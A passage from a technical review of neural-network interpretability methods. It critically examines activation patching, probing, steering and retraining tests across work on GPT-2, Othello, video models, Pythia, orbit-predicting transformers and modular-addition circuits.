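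Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each edit removed. At 100 percent the preference is gone on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name. In one layer, editing along the best direction removed 46.7 percent of the preference, but replacing all of the layer's activations with the donor's slightly strengthened it (−8 percent). They then removed the component of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network. This should have made little difference if the direction was genuine, but the effect fell to 13.5 percent. The same operation made much less difference to a direction from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. That direction removed 140.7 percent of the preference before the operation and 127.5 percent after it.

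Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such cases reflect how networks spread information over many units and should not be called illusions. Natural activations vary along directions that do not affect later layers, so a correct direction will usually have a component that does not affect them either. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues had found no structure worth explaining, because the edit changed the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the strength of the model's preference, because several parts of the model contribute to the answer, and a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it cannot reverse the answer alone.

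To show that the test for illusions rejects good directions, Wu and colleagues applied it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees is the correct unit. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so the readable component of any direction points along (0, 2, 1). For the third unit, (0, 0, 1), this component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Interchanging only this component raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction appears to be an illusion.

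This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The interchange formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the shortfall larger. Makelov and colleagues' argument about this network still fails, because the illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. A network with a single output has only one readable direction, and any interchange along it overwrites the output. The example therefore cannot show whether the test works in a layer with hundreds of readable directions, such as GPT-2's.

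The comparison with the whole layer is more convincing. Inserting a complete set of donor activations, which the layer really does produce, did not weaken the model's preference. The single direction had an effect only in combination with the rest of the target's activations, and that combination doesn't normally occur. The direction's effect is therefore not good evidence about how GPT-2 completes ordinary sentences, whether one calls it an illusion or a discovery about hidden structure.

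Other methods have this problem too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common kinds of edit push activations outside their natural range. This is sometimes harmless, but it can activate pathways that are otherwise dormant.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to find out how often edits work through them. The pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before, and the researchers could switch the pathways off to see which edits had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of the successful edits found by distributed alignment search got most of their effect from the planted pathways, as long as these pathways involved individual units leaving their normal range. On this task, two standard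 measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at finding these false successes.

Liu and Chen instead look at the layers after the edit. They force each later unit to stay within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the edit's effect disappears. This worked well when the planted pathways took units out of their range, but often failed when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. In the unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one experiment on verb agreement, where Liu and Chen had prevented the search from using the most natural directions. False successes that this test can detect therefore seem rare in ordinary use, but a search that optimises the output directly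 can find them when the genuine direction is unavailable.

### Editing the board in Othello

An intervention is more convincing when it should change the output in a detailed way, not just raise or lower it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. Players place black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. The network was given only the names of the squares, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. After training on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent.

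Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than linear probes did on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time on the trained network's best layer, compared with 26.2 percent on the same layer of an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that a single disc had changed colour. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, since later layers can recompute the original board from the unedited activations of earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in every following layer. Changing one disc makes certain moves legal and others illegal, so they checked whether the network's predictions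 matched the new board. They report that the edits could control the predictions in this way.

This is stronger evidence of use than a correlation with a single number, because an edit that only disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular board. It does not rule out a dormant pathway, however, because gradient descent could make any change to the activations that satisfied a flexible probe. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that researchers first thought the board was stored in a nonlinear form, until follow-up studies such as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler, linear one. The poor scores of the first linear probes were therefore another case in which a low score did not mean that the information was absent. A network can also use the board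 to choose legal moves without having a general model of the game, and retraining Othello networks on other tasks has given less favourable results.

### Steering the physics of generated videos

Steering pushes activations along a direction without copying a value from a donor. Models that generate videos, like Modgil's fluid networks, contain quantities that are easy to read but hard to steer.

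Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, studied three such models: Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They fed the models simulated scenes of rolling, colliding and flying balls, for which they knew every physical quantity exactly. Linear probes recovered the ball's speed from the activations at its position with an R² of 0.91 to 0.98. The R² for the strength of gravity, which can't be determined from a single frame, was 0.92, 0.90 and 0.61.

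They managed to steer only the direction in which a ball rolls. They took 52 starting points from which each model normally generated a ball rolling left, and pushed the activations towards "right" during the first quarter of generation. The ball then rolled right in 45 percent of the videos from Wan, 35 percent from CogVideoX and 31 percent from Open-Sora. With a text prompt asking for a ball that rolls right, the figures were 30, 1.7 and 4 percent.

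As a control, Kneifl and colleagues pushed in the opposite direction, which never made the ball roll right. This control is easy to pass, because the push was towards the motion that the ball already had. After the reversed push, the ball still rolled clearly left in 77 percent of the videos from Wan but in only 33 percent of those from Open-Sora. In the rest, the motion was too unclear to classify, so pushes of this size often disturb the video. Random pushes of the same size would show how many balls change direction because of the disturbance alone. Even so, the difference between the two directions is good evidence that the models use some of the information along them.

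Failing to steer the other quantities does not show that the models ignore them. The best probes for speed and gravity used activations averaged over many positions in the video. Such averages work poorly for editing because a ball occupies only a few positions, so adding one average direction everywhere mostly changes the background. Kneifl and colleagues estimate that averaging kept only about 3 percent of the signal in a related direction for the ball's motion. Editing with averaged directions failed even for the ball's rolling direction, which the models do use.

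In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked where in a video model physics is processed. A probe distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones best in the middle and later layers, such as layer 22 of 30 in one version of Wan. But when the researchers added noise to one layer at a time, noise in the early layers, around layers 3 to 5, made the generated videos least plausible. They suggest that the model establishes the physics early and that it only becomes easy to read in later layers. A simpler explanation is that noise in an early layer passes through more of the network and so does more damage of every kind. The researchers also judged plausibility with the same kind of probe, so the result depends partly on whether the probe is accurate on damaged videos.

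### Readable early in training, but rarely steerable

A network might learn to represent a quantity before it learns to use it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for such a delay in six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's makers published copies of each model saved during training, and Xun examined eight copies of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of simple question. He fixed his hypotheses and criteria before collecting the data.

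Xun tested whether a probe could read the answer from the activations, whether the model's own output favoured the right answer, and whether pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the output more than random pushes did. He scored the first two on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first training stage on. The largest model's output score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 during training. The pushes had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. In four early combinations they moved the output away from the right answer, and in one they helped, but that effect had vanished by the next stage. Changing the strength of the pushes made no difference.

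Xun summarises this as representations becoming readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable needs a comparison with untrained copies of the models, because a probe score of 0.99 after so little training, when the largest model's output was barely better than guessing, suggests that the answer may be easy to compute from the question's wording. The claim that they later become causal is stronger than the data support, because steering along these directions never became reliably effective, even at the end of training. Xun's planned analyses of when control emerges were inconclusive, and repeating the work with two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

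The failure to steer is also hard to interpret. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of size 1 was about 26 times the typical value at the start but less than half of it at the end. The test was also less sensitive in the larger models. In the two largest, random pushes typically had an effect of around 0.03, about twice the largest effect of the probe's direction in any model (0.016). Xun also pushed at only one layer, and later layers may have restored the original value from other positions in the text. Li and colleagues edited every following layer in Othello because of this problem. Xun's results are good evidence that a direction that works for reading often fails as a simple control, but they leave open whether the models use the same information by another route.

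## Retraining the network on a new task, and the dispute over planetary orbits

Editing a network's activations can show which information it uses for the task it already performs. But a law of nature applies to many tasks, and someone who understands gravitation can use it on unfamiliar problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this by retraining a network on a new task with very few examples and checking whether it relies on the law.

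Many rules can fit the same few examples but treat other cases differently. Researchers call a learner's tendency to prefer some of these rules its inductive bias. Suppose a network predicts orbits by tracking each planet's mass, position and velocity. If researchers then retrain it to predict another quantity that depends only on these, it should give the same answer for any two planets whose masses, positions and velocities match. A network that predicts orbits in some other way might not. In a thread about the work, Vafa (2025) compares this to the difference between Kepler and Newton. Kepler's rules predict orbits about as well as Newton's laws do, but Newton's laws also explain pendulums and cannonballs, so the difference appears only on new tasks.

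### Same state, same answer

The simplest world in the study is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa describes it as a frog jumping between lily pads and calling out "right", "left" or "stay" with each move. The network receives only the calls and learns to predict which calls can come next. For example, the frog cannot jump left from the first pad. The state of this world is the pad the frog is on.

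To test the network, Vafa and colleagues give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and retrain a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences of calls. The copy then labels other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, always starting from the original network, and calculate two scores. One measures whether sequences that end in the same state get the same answer, and the other whether sequences that end in different states get different answers. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With two equally likely labels, a scaling that does this is

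same-state score = 2a − 1
different-state score = 2(1 − b)

where a is the share of same-state pairs that get equal answers, and b is the share of different-state pairs that do. A perfect network has b = 0.5, because the random labels of two different states agree half the time.

Take three sequences: "right" (A) and "right, right, left" (B), which both end on the second pad, and "right, right" (C), which ends on the third. Suppose four retrained copies give these answers:

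| Copy | A (pad 2) | B (pad 2) | C (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B agree in three of the four copies, so a = 0.75 and the same-state score is 0.5. A and C agree in two copies and B and C in three, so the average agreement is b = 5/8 and the different-state score is 0.75. A network needs to score well on both, because one that always gives the same answer gets 1 for same-state and 0 for different-state, and one that gives random answers gets 0 and 1.

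The networks did well on rows of two or three positions. On a row of five, the transformer scored only 0.48 for same states and 0.68 for different states, although its top prediction for the next move was always possible. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer's weak result is therefore partly due to its design, not just to the task of predicting the next move.

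### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

The transformer's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move little between observations, though, so a high score is easy to get. The study's error figures imply that repeating a planet's last position would score about 0.998, on a scale where always guessing the average position on its orbit scores 0. The long-range predictions are better evidence that the transformer predicts orbits. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

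Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the transformer extrapolates from the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples, in which the quantity to learn was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. They retrained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset. Because the answers were now numbers rather than labels, they compared distances. If the transformer extrapolates from the state, its answers for two planets should be close when their states are close, and further apart when their states are further apart. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.

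The transformer's answers did not follow this pattern. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version, in which each system had only two bodies of comparable mass and every trajectory had two known answers, but the result was still poor.

### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the transformer to predict the force on a planet. They first used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied 1 percent of the true forces, but the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on 9,000 simulated systems with stars of different masses, and gave it two known forces from each test system. The masses are fixed within a system, so the transformer only had to infer how the force changes with distance.

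They applied symbolic regression to five samples of the predictions, each with 1,000 points. The right answer was a multiple of m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's, but the search returned these formulas instead:

1. [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂)
2. cos(cos(2.19m₁))
3. cos(sin(0.48/m₁))
4. sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)
5. cos(cos(e^m₂))

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. If the search used solar masses as its unit of mass, as the simulation did, the second formula is nearly constant at about 0.54, because no simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

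Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples were random draws from the predictions of one retrained network, which computes a single function. A simpler explanation is that no short law describes this function, so the search fit the irregularities of each sample differently. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they reveal little about what the network computed instead.

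The oracle recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so neither the data nor the search explains the transformer's failure to do so. But the oracle received the true masses and distances, while the transformer had to infer them from the positions. A comparison with a transformer trained from scratch on the same forces would be more informative, because it would show whether learning to predict orbits had helped. Vafa and colleagues made this comparison for the row of positions and for Othello.

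They also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions of a planet in five simulated systems, along with ten true forces per system, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training texts. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model could have learned the law and still failed to recognise that it applied. This is a failure to use knowledge unprompted. Much stronger models have since replaced these three.

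### Othello and the legal next moves

Li and colleagues' edits had shown that an Othello network's predictions depend on its internal representation of the board. Vafa and colleagues tested whether their own Othello networks also rely on the board when they learn a new task. Their trained transformer did worse on both scores than an untrained copy. The table also gives its accuracy on three other tasks, for which they retrained it for longer.

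| Test | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same answer | 0.714 | 0.668 |
| Different board, different answer | 0.840 | 0.593 |
| Are there more black or white discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Which colour has more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

In the table, training on Othello worsened the transformer's two scores but made it much better at learning real properties of the board. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores generally did better on the three tasks, but comparing the transformer with its untrained copy gives the opposite result.

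The random labels probably explain much of this. Two boards that differ by one disc get unrelated labels, so a perfect score requires a network to treat them as entirely different. A network that represents the board square by square would be more likely to give them similar answers, which lowers its different-state score but is useful for counting discs. The scores also depend on the amount of retraining data. With 10 examples, the trained transformer scored 0.86 for same boards and 0.36 for different ones, and with 500 examples it scored 0.58 and 0.85. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the network does not treat the whole board as a single unit when it learns a new task, but weak evidence that it encodes little information about the board.

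Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network can predict a legal move without distinguishing them. To test this, they split the different-state score by whether the two boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 when they did and 0.63 when they didn't, and the other four kinds of network showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to reproduce the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

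The explanation is consistent with what the networks learned to do and with the result of Li and colleagues, who judged their edits by the legal moves. But it can only be partial, because a score of 0.63 is also well below 1. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike in other ways, which alone would make a network more likely to give them the same answer. Comparing pairs of boards that differ in the same number of discs would separate the two explanations.

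### The reply: reading the network before retraining it

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the orbit network had learned physics and that retraining destroyed that knowledge. They repeated the force experiment with a transformer of the same size, but also left a copy of the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. They tested every method on 50 sets of orbits that differed systematically from the training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true forces, and the average error as a percentage of the true value.

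| Method | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the unchanged network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The force was thus much easier to recover from the original network's activations than from its input or from the retrained network. This is an important objection to Vafa and colleagues' force experiment, because poor predictions after retraining do not show that the original network lacked the information if a simple probe can find it there.

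The score of 0.91 needs better controls. Internò and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's work on control tasks, but they don't report tests with random labels or an untrained network, even in the appendices. They also chose the probe's layer using the same 50 test sets, which makes the score somewhat too favourable.

Part of the correlation could also come from predicting the direction of the force accurately. The force on a planet always points towards the star, so a probe that recovered only this direction would get much of the force right without any information about how gravity weakens with distance. This would matter most if Internò and colleagues scaled the forces in each sequence so that the largest was 1, as Vafa and colleagues did for the solar system. Separate scores for the direction and size of the force would show whether the probe had recovered both.

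*RigidBench* (2026), a study of physics in video models, includes examples of the missing controls. It fits the same probes to the video model Wan, to a fully retrained version and to a version with random weights, and repeats every fit with shuffled labels. Even with these controls, a high probe score would show only that the orbit transformer's activations contain information about the force, not that the transformer uses it. If the transformer did use it, editing the activations to double the probe's force reading should make the predicted path bend more sharply towards the star. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Internò and colleagues tried such an edit.

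### The recovered inverse-square term

Internò and colleagues also applied symbolic regression to the probe's output. They list three formulas for the size of the force:

1. 1 / (1/r + 1.16)
2. sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))
3. 0.1/r² + sin(…)

They present the third formula, which scored best, as a recovery of the inverse-square law and call its sine term residual noise. They do not say what is inside the sine. Since 0.1/r² falls to 0.001 at a distance of 10, even a small sine term would outweigh it for distant planets. The inverse-square term also lacks the two masses, which Newton's law multiplies together. The first formula has a more basic error, because it makes the force grow with distance.

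Internò and colleagues' search returned a 1/r² term in one of three formulas, which is a hint of Newton's law of gravitation. Lemos and colleagues' search returned the complete law, with both masses, from a network that had much of classical mechanics built in. Internò and colleagues could strengthen their case by checking whether the 1/r² term reappears in new samples.

The formula they give for the retrained network is the first of Vafa and colleagues' five formulas, with the same constants, rather than one from their own version of the experiment. It is therefore poor evidence for their explanation of how retraining causes damage.

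### Did narrow data erase the physics?

According to that explanation, the retraining data were too narrow. The star had the same mass in every system, and most of the forces were nearly the same size. The network could therefore fit the data without tracking distance or speed, and it lost its representation of both.

The solar system data do have this weakness. Vafa and colleagues scaled each planet's forces so that its largest was 1. Most planets have nearly circular orbits, so the scaled force stays between roughly 0.8 and 1 for all except Mercury and Mars. In these data, the pull on distant Neptune appears as strong as the pull on Earth. A network could hardly learn from them that gravity weakens with distance, and training on them would not reward it for using this fact if it had already learned it.

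But the five strange formulas came from the other experiment, with 9,000 systems. The star's mass in that experiment ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's, and Vafa and colleagues did not scale the forces, so narrow data cannot explain the formulas. Internò and colleagues also do not repeat the test with 100 small datasets, on which Vafa and colleagues base their main conclusion. The reply therefore weakens the solar-system result much more than the rest of the study.

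Internò and colleagues' comparison between the probe and retraining is also uneven. The probe learned from 10,000 varied trajectories, while the retrained network learned from data with a single star mass. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and larger steps are more likely to damage what a network has already learned. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001 for retraining, five times the 0.0002 that Vafa and colleagues found worked best on the solar system after trying rates up to 0.0005. All of these differences may have contributed to the fall from 0.91 to 0.05.

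The direct evidence of erasure is modest. Internò and colleagues took the 20% of units whose weights had changed most and found the one whose activation correlated best with distance or speed. After retraining, the best correlation was about 0.15 lower. They conclude that the network had lost its representation of distance and so could not express the inverse-square law. But a drop of 0.15 is not a complete loss, and the best single unit would not reveal information spread over many units. Fitting a linear probe for distance to the retrained network would be a much better test.

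Independent evidence shows that retraining can seriously damage a physics network. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) studied Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter network that had learned to predict 19 kinds of simulated physical system. They retrained it on simulated flow around a cylinder and tested it on ten of the datasets it had learned before. After 20 passes through the new data, its error in predicting one step ahead rose 35-fold for waves scattering from a staircase-shaped surface and 28-fold for a model of flow on a planet's surface, but only 7 percent for one set of magnetised flows.

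The largest ratios partly reflect how small the original errors were. For the staircase, the error rose from 0.0011 to about 0.037, still far below the 0.136 from copying the previous frame. For the planetary flows, it reached 0.020, not much better than the 0.026 from copying. In absolute terms, the error tended to rise more for data whose activations resembled those for the cylinder. This suggests that retraining on a closely related task, such as predicting forces after orbits, could be especially destructive, although the pattern comes from only ten datasets.

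However, Walrus learned its new task well while forgetting the old ones, whereas Vafa and colleagues' transformer did badly on its new task. Forgetting can explain this poor performance only if the transformer lost the knowledge that the new task required, and Mian and colleagues' results do not show that this usually happens.

They also found a partial remedy. Retraining the network on measurements of real flow around a cylinder raised its error on the simulated flow from 0.045 to 0.377. When simulated flow made up 1 percent of the retraining data, the error stayed below 0.13. Anyone who repeats the force experiment could likewise mix in some of the original orbits. If the network still predicted orbits well but predicted forces poorly, general forgetting would no longer be a plausible explanation for the poor force predictions.

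### When retraining makes a failed network look competent

Retraining can also produce the opposite error. Internò and colleagues trained several networks to predict simulations of exploding stars, and none predicted the explosions well. A linear probe for the internal energy of the gas also did badly, with an average error of 140 percent and a correlation of 0.21. After they retrained the whole network to predict the energy, the error fell to 18 percent and the correlation rose to 0.71. Someone who saw only the results after retraining might have concluded that the network had learned how the explosion works.

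The error of 18 percent had an uncertainty of about the same size, but it is true that a large network can learn a new task from the retraining data alone. To detect this, researchers can train an untrained copy of the network on the same data, as Vafa and colleagues did with Othello. If the copy does equally well, the result is no evidence of what the original network had learned before retraining.

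In two other simulations, Internò and colleagues report that the probe recovered real physics from the unchanged networks. For a turbulent layer of gas, symbolic regression on the probe's output gave an energy density of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the true factor of 1.5. But pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the probe needed only to recover it from the activations. This result is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned a law.

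A linear probe on the raw input did much worse than the probe on the activations, with a correlation of 0.32 against 0.83. This seems to contradict the previous point, but the two probes were built differently. The probe on the activations used the same weights at every grid point and added up the results. The probe on the raw input had a separate weight for each of 65,536 numbers and only nine simulations to learn from. With shared weights, it could have multiplied the pressure by 1.5 everywhere and come close to the right answer without any network.

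For the outer layers of a giant star, the formula for the internal energy was 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where P is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed of the gas towards or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues call the second term a valid correction for kinetic energy because its units are right. Checking units can rule out some wrong formulas, but it cannot show that a term belongs in the law, and internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the gas's overall motion. The term may improve the fit because fast-moving gas in this star also tends to be hot, or for some other reason particular to the simulation.

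### Separating what the network knows from what retraining does

Vafa and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the transformer failed to learn Newtonian mechanics and attribute this to its poor map of space and a tendency to fit ellipses. Internò and colleagues regard the failure as largely a product of the measurement. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since probing an unchanged network tests whether information about the force is present, while retraining tests whether the network uses that information when it learns something else.

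Neither test shows whether the network uses the force to predict orbits. Liao and Cao place Vafa and colleagues' work among studies of what is present in a network. But a network could contain the force in readable form and still fail the retraining test because it had organised its knowledge around something else. It could also use the force to predict orbits and then lose it during retraining.

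An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving the same labelled forces, a few at first and then more, to three learners: the trained transformer, an untrained copy, and a linear probe on the trained transformer with its weights frozen. If the trained transformer needed far fewer examples than the untrained copy, learning orbits would have taught it something useful about forces. If the probe succeeded with a few examples and the retrained transformer did not, the problem would be the retraining. If both the probe and the retrained transformer needed thousands of examples, the force might be readable in principle but play little part in how the network generalises.

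Even this experiment would need someone to propose the law first. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their scores require a specified state, such as the Newtonian state or the set of legal moves, and measure only how well a network matches it. In the MIT article, Vafa hopes that networks that do well where the truth is known will deserve more trust where it is unknown. Testing them this way is a reasonable way to rule out bad training methods, but it is a much weaker reason to believe a particular answer, because the same transformer design did well on a row of three positions and badly on a row of five.

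## Telling apart different laws that make the same predictions

A network could predict a planet's next position by Newton's method, calculating the Sun's pull and how it bends the planet's path, or by Kepler's, fitting an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continuing along it. For a single planet the two methods give the same answer, so accurate predictions cannot show which one the network uses. A successful probe for force cannot show this either if a network that fits ellipses would contain the same information. To support a particular law, researchers need to name its rivals and find a test on which the laws would give different results.

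### Newton or Kepler

Liu and colleagues first asked why Vafa and colleagues' transformer had not extrapolated from Newton's laws. The transformer received rounded coordinates as separate symbols, so it had to learn from the data which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Linear probes predicted a symbol's position from its 768-number embedding with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit drawn with these probes broke up into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map of space cannot reliably calculate distances, let alone gravity.

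The poor map is a plausible handicap, but the score of 0.86 describes only the embeddings, before any layer has processed them. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have distinguished positions much more finely than the embeddings do.

Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates instead of symbols. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding random errors to the past positions during training made the predictions much more stable. They varied how many past positions each transformer could use, then probed for the force on the planet and for the shape of its ellipse, described by the lengths of its two half-axes and a vector pointing to the planet's closest approach. The table gives the approximate R² of these probes.

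| Positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a short memory leads the network to compute forces, while a long one leads it to fit ellipses. Networks with longer memories also predicted better over many steps, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred the supposedly Keplerian network.

The contrast between the two networks is more informative than a single high score. But all the evidence comes from probes, and each score comes from whichever layer scored highest. There are also reasons to expect similar scores whatever procedure the networks use.

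### Why the force is readable in any case

Let r₋, r₀ and r₊ be a planet's previous, present and next positions, a time Δt apart. By the standard finite-difference formula, its acceleration is approximately

a ≈ (r₊ − 2r₀ + r₋) / Δt²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of three positions. A network with a memory of two positions takes r₋ and r₀ as inputs and outputs r₊. If one layer's activations contain all three, a linear probe can read the acceleration from them, and therefore the force per unit of mass, even if the network got r₊ from a giant lookup table.

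Take a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration towards the Sun is also 1, and use Liu and colleagues' time step of 0.2. As the planet crosses the x axis, its x coordinates at three successive steps are 0.980, 1 and 0.980. The formula gives an acceleration of −0.997, and the correct value is −1.

The formula cannot explain the whole score of 0.999, because it fails when the force changes a lot within one step. At the closest point of the smallest and most elongated orbit in the data, the acceleration is 100, but the formula gives about 19. However, the force depends only on the planet's present position, which the network receives as an input, so a probe might recover the force even from random layers. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the score needs no learning.

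The same close approach also casts doubt on the Newtonian interpretation. The simplest Newtonian procedure rearranges the formula to get the next position:

r₊ ≈ 2r₀ − r₋ + aΔt²

Here a is the acceleration at the present position. Starting from the closest point of that elongated orbit, this formula gives −3.5 for the planet's next x coordinate, but the correct value is −0.29. If the network with two positions predicts such passages well, it must be computing something more complicated than one step with the present force, even though a probe can read that force almost perfectly.

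The ellipse scores have a similar weakness. In these data, 100 positions always cover at least one full orbit. Over a full orbit, a planet's average position lies on the long axis of its ellipse, and its distance from the Sun is 1.5 times half the length of that axis times the eccentricity (how elongated the ellipse is). A network that only averaged its inputs would therefore contain much information about the ellipse, even if it did not use an ellipse to make predictions.

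### An intervention that would decide

Researchers could edit the force and the ellipse separately inside the network and see which edit changes the predicted path. For the circular orbit of radius 1, the two procedures imply different results:

| Edit | Network that computes forces | Network that continues an ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Double the force but keep the ellipse | The next position is about 0.04 closer to the Sun | No change |
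| Substitute another ellipse through the same point but keep the force and velocity | No change | The next position lies on the new ellipse |

The force edit could give a false success. The finite-difference formula contains the next position, r₊, so the probe's direction in a late layer probably overlaps with that position, and pushing along it would change the output of any network. Liao and Cao had the same problem with momentum. Researchers should therefore edit an earlier layer, where a probe cannot yet read the next position.

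Researchers could also test the 100-position network without access to its activations, by giving it a long history on one orbit followed by several positions on another, as if something had knocked the planet off course. A network that computes forces needs only the last two positions, so it should follow the new orbit. A network that fits an ellipse to the whole history should predict something between the two orbits. The test needs several positions on the new orbit, rather than one or two, because training with random errors rewards a network for ignoring an occasional odd position.

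### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied small transformers that had learned this task, with p = 113 according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They concluded that the transformers turned addition into rotation around a circle, and supported this by analysing the weights and activations and by removing parts of the computation.

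*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this procedure the clock algorithm and describes an alternative. Both place each number a on a circle of radius 1 at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. On an ordinary clock face, k is 1.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles. To do this, it has to multiply coordinates:

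cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

with a similar formula for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos w(a + b − c)

which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. The score is

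|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the two points, which lies on a line through the centre at 15 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 30. The midpoint of 6 and 7, whose sum is also 1, lies on the same line but much further from the centre. The points 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 3 and 9, although the first pair sums to 10 and the second to 0, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish these pairs with this circle alone.

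| Sum | Clock score for the correct answer | Pizza score for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 + 8 | 1 | 0 |

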